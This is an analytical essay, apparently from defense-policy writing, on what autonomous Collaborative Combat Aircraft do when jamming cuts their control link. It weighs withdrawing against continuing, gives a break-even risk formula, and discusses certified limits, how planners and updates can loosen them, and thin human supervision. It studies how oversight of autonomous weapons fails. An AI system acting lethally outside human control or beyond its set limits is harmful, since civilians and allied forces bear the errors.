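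Heather Penney, a former F-16 pilot at the Mitchell Institute for Aerospace Studies, points out in *Five Imperatives for Developing Collaborative Combat Aircraft for Teaming Operations* (2022) that crewed formations already fly with "comm-out" plans, which pilots call contracts. When a pilot rocks the wings or gives some other cue, the formation switches to a plan that everyone learned before takeoff. Precise timing replaces radio calls. Each aircraft must stay within the limits set by the mission's objective, the rules of engagement and the briefing.

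Timing is a strong reason for a jet to continue its mission after losing its link, because other people may be depending on it. Suppose a CCA is due to attack an enemy radar at 14:10, two minutes before two crewed fighters fly through the radar's coverage. If the CCA loses its link at 14:05 and goes home, the fighters may arrive without knowing that the radar is still working.

The war in Ukraine also shows why a backup plan has to be in place before the link fails. Russian jamming repeatedly disrupted GPS and tactical data links, and Ukrainian units fell back on voice and couriers (Mitchell Institute, 2026). A CCA can't use couriers. It could use a camera to see a fighter rock its wings as a signal, but only at short range and in clear air.

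Penney also distinguishes directive control, in which a pilot gives detailed instructions, from descriptive control, in which the pilot states a goal and leaves the method to the drone. The main danger she identifies is that software most needs detailed instructions in unfamiliar situations, which it can misread, but a confusing situation leaves the pilot the least time to give them. A lost link makes this worse because the jet must work from a goal alone, and the pilot can't step in when the goal stops making sense.

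### Let the commander choose

The right lost-link behavior may depend on the mission. CSIS's *Cockpit or Command Center* argues that in a fast-changing fight, the pilot leading it should direct the CCAs, while a command center should direct them when the aim is to concentrate many aircraft on one objective. In both cases, the drones should be able to act on their own initiative within the mission's limits. The analysis is about who gives the orders, not lost links, but the same reasoning supports different lost-link settings for different missions. Penney likewise wants people to write the comm-out plan during mission planning.

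The table gives some invented examples.

| Mission | Possible lost-link setting | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training flight at home | Withdraw | No combat value to weigh against the risk to the public |
| Attack on a selected radar in open country | Continue until the order expires | Other aircraft depend on the timing |
| Patrol near a city | Withdraw | Airliners and civilians may enter the area |
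| Escort of crewed fighters | Stay on a set path with weapons locked | The jet can still distract enemy radars |

If the settings vary from flight to flight, an enemy can't be sure what jamming will achieve. The commander can also consider information that no certified software has, such as whether refugees are using a road.

But the choice may be out of date by the time the link fails, and commanders who are short of aircraft will be tempted to choose "continue" every time. Each setting also adds to the testing. With three settings, the 360 combinations of weapon load, fuel, link failure and flight phase in the earlier test plan become 1,080.

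Handovers create another difficulty. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Jensen, who commands the Air Force's Experimental Operations Unit, told a panel in February 2026 that he expects dozens of people may interact with one CCA in a day (Air & Space Forces Association, *Integrating CCAs into the Operational Force*, 2026). A pilot who takes over a drone in flight needs to see its lost-link setting. Otherwise, the pilot may expect the drone to leave when it is set to stay.

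### Public statements since 2025

Officials have said much more about trust than about lost links. At the February panel, Jensen and two other Air Force officers discussed how CCAs would join the force, but none explained what a CCA does when an enemy jams it. Jensen said every crew in a large formation has to trust a CCA to stay in its assigned block of altitudes. In training, he added, it also must not fly into another aircraft's block on its way back to base. An automatic withdrawal would have to meet the same standard, with no supervisor to correct the jet's path.

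Aerospace America reports that speakers at a 2026 aerospace conference acknowledged the risk of spoofed communications. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Borger of Air Combat Command said that Directive 3000.09 requires humans to remain in control of lethal decisions. His description is stricter than the directive's text. Major Trent McMullen, who tests autonomous software on XQ-58 drones, said his team makes the software request permission before every simulated shot. Neither officer was describing a lost-link rule. If the Air Force kept McMullen's practice in combat, however, a jet without a link would get no answer and would have to hold fire, though it could continue the rest of its mission.

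Jason Levin of Anduril told Janes that the company's YFQ-44A carries out a mission plan by itself and "returns to land at the push of a button", while an operator supervises but doesn't steer. Aerospace America's *Anduril Industries Talks Autonomy, Fury’s History-Making Flight and What Comes Next* reports that the jet needed only one button push to fly from takeoff to landing in October 2025. A jet with those abilities could follow any of the three designs, since its contingency logic could trigger the same return automatically or leave the mission plan running. Levin's remarks don't indicate which design Anduril built.

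### When continuing is worthwhile

The choice between withdrawing and continuing depends on how much the rest of the sortie is worth and how likely the jet is to make a grave error, such as attacking a friendly aircraft or a bus full of civilians. If V is the value of continuing, C is the cost of a grave error and p is the chance of one per unsupervised sortie, continuing is worthwhile only if

p < V ÷ C

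Suppose commanders judge that a grave error would do as much harm as losing 200 sorties. Then V is 1 and C is 200, and the chance of such an error has to be below 0.5 percent.

V is rarely exactly one sortie. If continuing adds a 5 percent chance of losing a jet that would otherwise fly ten more sorties, the expected loss is half a sortie, so V falls from 1 to 0.5 and the limit falls to 0.25 percent. But withdrawing may leave a crewed fighter exposed. If it adds a 1 percent chance of losing a fighter and pilot that commanders value at 100 sorties, V rises from 1 to 2 and the limit rises to 1 percent.

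Kendall's more recent remarks support a high value for V. In July 2026 he said that in simulations the side with CCAs was beating the side without them and losing no crewed fighters. Defense News doesn't report whether the simulated enemy jammed the drones' links, so the result shows what CCAs are worth while they stay in the fight, but little about how often they would have to leave it. He also expects that air battles may soon pit one side's CCAs against the other's. *‘It’s not science fiction’* (Barrett, 2026) reports that experts at a conference that September warned of fast, reckless enemy AI that may not operate under the same oversight. If an enemy's drones keep fighting when both sides' links fail, the US gives up more by withdrawing its own, but an American jet is no less likely to hit the wrong target.

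The chance of an error also grows as the last order ages. In the next example, the mission has an hour left and each minute is worth a sixtieth of a sortie. The chance of a grave error is 0.0004 percent in the first minute, 0.0008 percent in the second, and so on.

| Time the jet continues | Value gained, in sorties | Chance of a grave error | Average cost of errors, in sorties | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
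| 0 minutes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 minutes | 0.33 | 0.08% | 0.17 | +0.17 |
| 40 minutes | 0.67 | 0.33% | 0.66 | +0.01 |
| 60 minutes | 1.00 | 0.73% | 1.46 | −0.46 |

Continuing for 20 minutes is better than withdrawing at once, which is better than continuing for the full hour. A time limit can therefore be more useful than a choice between staying and leaving, if someone can estimate how fast the risk grows.

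The jet could also continue with its weapons locked. Suppose a grave error cancels the value of 200 sorties. An armed jet that provides a full sortie's value with a 0.4 percent chance of a grave error has a net gain of 0.2 sorties. A locked jet that only distracts the enemy might provide 0.3 with a 0.01 percent chance, for a net gain of 0.28. The armed jet passes the break-even test, but the locked one is the better choice. If distraction is worth only 0.2, the armed jet is slightly better. Kendall described the Increment 1 aircraft as weapons carriers and said that later ones could carry sensors and perhaps electronic warfare equipment, so later CCAs may be more useful with their weapons locked.

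A fleet can pass the test and still make an unacceptable number of errors. If 500 CCAs each fly once a day for 30 days, and half of those flights continue without a link, they fly 7,500 unsupervised sorties. An error rate of 0.5 percent would produce about 38 grave errors, which would cancel out everything the sorties achieved. A tenth of that rate would still produce about four. The fourth may do more harm than the first, because an ally that accepted one accident as bad luck could close its bases after several.

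There is no established figure for p, the probability that an unsupervised sortie results in a grave error. Engineers would need about 600 unsupervised sorties without such an error to show with 95 percent confidence that p is below 0.5 percent. An enemy can also deliberately raise p by jamming the jet's link when an airliner is nearby or by drawing the jet toward a town. Commanders can choose withdrawal without knowing p, and until they have a credible estimate, it is the safer default near civilians. Continuing briefly without a link is much easier to justify over open sea, against a target that a pilot has already selected.

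### What certification fixes and what it leaves open

Whichever design the Air Force chooses, certified logic can set firm boundaries around the jet's behavior. The mission software makes the decisions inside them.

| Matter | What certified logic can fix | What it leaves to the mission software |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace | The outer boundary and the permitted altitudes | Where to fly inside them, and whether to approach a missile battery |
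| Fuel | The amount at which the jet must leave | How to use the fuel above that amount |
| Recovery | The route home, holding points and landing site | Whether to leave earlier than the rules require |
| Weapons | The conditions that block a release | Recognizing the target, and deciding when to fire |
| Other drones | Separate altitudes and fixed shares of the missiles | Which drone attacks which target, and what the rest do if one is lost |

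Tactics can be surprising without breaking any of these limits. Penney describes a defense company's simulation in which a swarm of autonomous aircraft bunched together on the way to a target, accepting losses on the outside of the group so that those in the middle would get through. Every aircraft in such a group could stay inside its airspace with plenty of fuel, so a border check and a fuel rule would not prevent the tactic, whether a commander approved of it or was appalled by it.

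The same gap appears when jets have to cooperate. Suppose a pilot has approved two enemy fighters as targets, and two CCAs then lose contact with their supervisor and with each other. If each jet picks a target at random, they choose the same fighter half the time and leave the other free. A rule such as "the northern jet takes the northern target" prevents that until the enemy fighters cross paths or one of the CCAs is shot down. After that, the mission software has to infer what the other jet is probably doing.

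Identifying targets correctly is the hardest part to certify. A lockout can block a missile launch against an aircraft outside the approved area. But if the jet's sensors mistake an airliner inside that area for the fighter it is approved to attack, every condition for launch may appear to be met.

The certified limits still cap the harm a bad decision can do. A jet with two missiles can make at most two wrong attacks, and only inside its assigned area and before its order expires. The size of the area and how long the order lasts therefore matter as much as the quality of the code that enforces these limits.

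### How the limits can loosen

Planners can widen the limits without changing the certified software. Jensen said that mission planning has to produce a "constraint set" for how a CCA works with the rest of the force. That set may include attack areas, link timers or expiry times for orders, but this is an inference. In a documented precedent, a wrongly entered altitude put the lost-link profile of an older aircraft, the border Predator B, below its protected airspace.

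Changes to several settings can compound. With an area 10 kilometers in radius and an order that lasts five minutes, an unsupervised jet has about 314 square kilometers in which to make a mistake. If planners extend the radius to 100 kilometers and the order to 30 minutes, the area grows a hundredfold and the time sixfold, so the product of area and time grows 600-fold. An authority that approved each range separately may never have considered both maximums together. It could rule out that combination by capping the product.

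Commanders can also accept more risk in wartime. Air Force policy already lets them approve flights when a timely airworthiness assessment isn't feasible. According to Aerospace America, Colonel Alec Spencer, whose office approves which weapons an Air Force aircraft can carry, said in 2026 that he wants engineers to stop seeking a 99.9 percent solution every time and accept an 80 percent one when the need is urgent. They describe the remaining risk, and he accepts it for the Air Force. The 80 percent refers to how complete the engineering answer is, not to the weapon's reliability.

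Spencer was talking about fitting weapons to aircraft. No public statement applies his approach to contingency logic, though commanders would presumably face the same pressure there. If a commander sends CCAs into heavier jamming than engineers tested, the fuel rule and the lockout still work as written, but the test evidence doesn't cover those conditions.

Software updates are the third source of change. Jensen hopes crews will eventually report a problem after landing and receive a fix the next morning, though he said this might be "a little ways off". Kendall recalled flying in an F-16 whose testers ran a million simulations overnight, adjusted its AI software and flew again the next day.

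Those plans are documented, but the claim that fast updates would loosen certified limits is an inference, and the separation between the two bodies of software is meant to prevent that. Even if the separation works, new tactics can bring the jet to its limits more often, and repeated updates make a serious fault more likely. If each nightly update has a 1 percent chance of introducing one, the chance of at least one in a month is about 26 percent. The contingency logic may also need changes during a war, for instance after an enemy learns how to trigger a withdrawal. Engineers would then have to choose between leaving a known weakness in place and flying a fix that has had little testing.

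### Thin supervision while the link works

A jet can also be poorly supervised when its link works perfectly. Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, warned in December 2026 that "we risk drowning people in the data". Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, notes that past proposals ranged from three to eight CCAs for each crewed fighter. If a pilot can spare 12 seconds of every minute for the drones, each gets four seconds in a group of three, but only one and a half in a group of eight.

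Pilots may also choose to watch less. Colonel Helfrich said at the February panel that pilots in early trials wanted to see and control everything a CCA did. After they had watched it perform hundreds of times in simulation, they asked for less information and gave it broader orders. The designers want this because a pilot who checks every turn can't fight. But pilots who have seen hundreds of normal flights may have seen very few with a jammed link, so their trust may not be justified when the link is jammed.

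The break-even comparison can therefore overstate how much safety is lost when a jet's link fails. If the pilot could give the jet only a second or two of attention each minute, it may be only slightly more dangerous without supervision. This is a better argument for keeping the certified limits on at all times than for relaxing them after the link is lost.

### What exercises have disclosed

Analysts have long told the military to practice without reliable communications. Andrew Metrick of the Center for a New American Security said the services should assume their communications will fail in places (quoted in Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*).

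The first large American exercise with CCAs, Emerald Flag, was only beginning in early December 2026. Two YFQ-42s and two YFQ-44s flew about 1,785 miles to it, from Creech Air Force Base in Nevada to Tyndall in Florida (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*). The exercise usually focuses on new networks and ways of commanding aircraft. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer crewed fighters in a small offensive mission. He wanted to learn, among other things, whether the radio and the "target" button work properly.

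Those are reasonable questions for a first attempt, but they concern a link that nobody is trying to break. By 3 December the Air Force had published no results, and its stated aims didn't include testing lost-link behavior. Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat flew in another large exercise, Valiant Shield, earlier in the year. It isn't part of the Air Force's CCA program, so its performance is weak evidence about the two American designs.

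Even a demanding Emerald Flag exercise would provide little evidence of reliability. If range staff cut the link to each of the four jets five times and the contingency logic worked all 20 times, the result would show with 95 percent confidence only that the logic fails less than about 14 percent of the time. The exercise could reveal more about people, such as whether fighter pilots notice that a drone has lost its link and can predict where it will go.

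Kendall told the July roundtable that he looked forward to seeing CCAs in Red Flag, the Air Force's main air combat exercise, but feared that people would use early setbacks as an excuse to "retreat" from the program. Jamming is likely to cause some of those setbacks, so organizers who want the program to look good would have a reason to leave jamming out of the first exercises. If they did, commanders would have to choose their lost-link settings without having seen how they work against an opponent.
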